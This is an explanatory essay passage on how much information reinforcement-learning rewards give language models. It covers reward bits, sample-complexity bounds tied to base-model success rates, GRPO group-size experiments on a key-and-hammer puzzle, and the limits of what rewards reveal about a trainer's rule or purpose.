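In the Twitter dispute, Rishabh Agarwal objected that one reward can matter much more than another. A pass carries about 20 bits if the attempt succeeds once in a million tries, but only about 3.3 if it succeeds once in ten. This is consistent with the ceiling, which limits the average over passes and failures. Ahmad Beirami pointed out that an expert who supplies a rare correct solution gives the learner all 20 bits at once.

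Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how the base model's chance of success, α, affects the number of rewards a learner needs. In their model, each problem has one correct response of N tokens, and training adjusts only the final layer of the network. To reach an error rate of ε on problems where the base model succeeds with probability at least α, the number of rewards needed is about

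(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here γ measures how clearly the network's features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. With a target error of 1%, a base model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 200/γ² rewards, while one that succeeds once in a million tries needs about 1,000,000/γ². No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

If the base model is no better than random guessing, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the response, as in the lock with 20 choices. If each correct token is rewarded, the number of rewards needed grows only in proportion to the length, as it did when the lock had a light.

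Clay and colleagues found a similar threshold when they rewarded small models for producing a specific film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after 40 steps without progress, while one that started at about 0.5% never learned. When the reward instead measured how close the output was to the quotation, training could teach behaviour that the base model almost never produced.

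Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, worked out how many successes a run needs. They pretrained small models on 9 million games of a puzzle in which, for example, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. In some games the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. If locks change in 5% of games, then after two failures with the key there is a 57% chance that the lock has changed, so the hammer is the better choice. They made switching to the hammer rare in the pretraining games, then trained the models with GRPO.

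Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all fail produces no update, so learning the switch depends on how many groups contain at least one attempt that switches and wins. This number, which can be estimated from the base model before training, predicted the outcome across 400 runs. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning the switch. The chance was one in ten with 10 groups and nine in ten with 80.

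For the same total number of attempts, larger groups did worse. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did in groups of 256. Every attempt in a group is at the same problem, so a second win adds little to the first. Repeating a problem later in training helped, because each repeat forms a new group with a new chance of a win. When the models saw the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, all 10 runs learned the switch instead of 1 of 10. When the switch was very rare, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the models even less likely to try the hammer. With four or eight times as many groups, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, almost exactly as predicted.

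In most runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for either all nine of the puzzle's tested rules or none of them. In one run, it learned to switch tools for a rule on which it had never tried the alternative during training. It had learned one general habit, "switch after the default fails", which takes very few bits to describe. Learning this habit took about 35 successful groups, which shows how far gradient training can fall short of the information-theoretic limit.

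Richer feedback can help with both the rare successes and the low ceiling. Susan Zhang pointed out in the dispute that the 1-bit limit applies to pass/fail rewards for whole episodes. A pass or fail for each of T tokens would allow up to T bits. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* makes a similar case for research agents, which may work on a task for 5 to 30 minutes. Each run leaves a detailed log of what the agent did and where it went wrong, and the final score leaves out nearly all of it. The article proposes that evaluators also explain their scores in writing. At Ord's 3 bits per token, a 100-token comment could carry up to 300 bits, though many of those bits would concern its wording.

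### Which rule, and not why

Thinking Machines says the bits from rewards show "which member of a discrete set of reward functions" the learner faces. Suppose a trainer marks mathematics answers by one of 1,024 equally likely rules. Some rules check only the final number, while others also require a particular layout or penalise long answers. Identifying the rule takes 10 bits, so 10 episodes are enough if the learner can choose attempts that half of the remaining rules would pass. A run with 90,000 rewards provides far more rewards than this requires, and a 208-bit update could store those 10 bits 20 times over.

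The learner still couldn't distinguish some reward rules. For example, a rule that checks only the final number and one that also checks the reasoning give identical rewards to a model that never reaches the right number by faulty reasoning.

Rewards reveal even less about the reason for the rule. One company may reward correct answers to build a tutor for schoolchildren, and another to come first on a benchmark. If both apply the same rule to the same problems, their rewards follow the same distribution. Given the rule, the rewards therefore carry zero bits about which company is training the model. The model may still predict the company well, but only from other evidence, such as its pretraining text or the wording of the problems.
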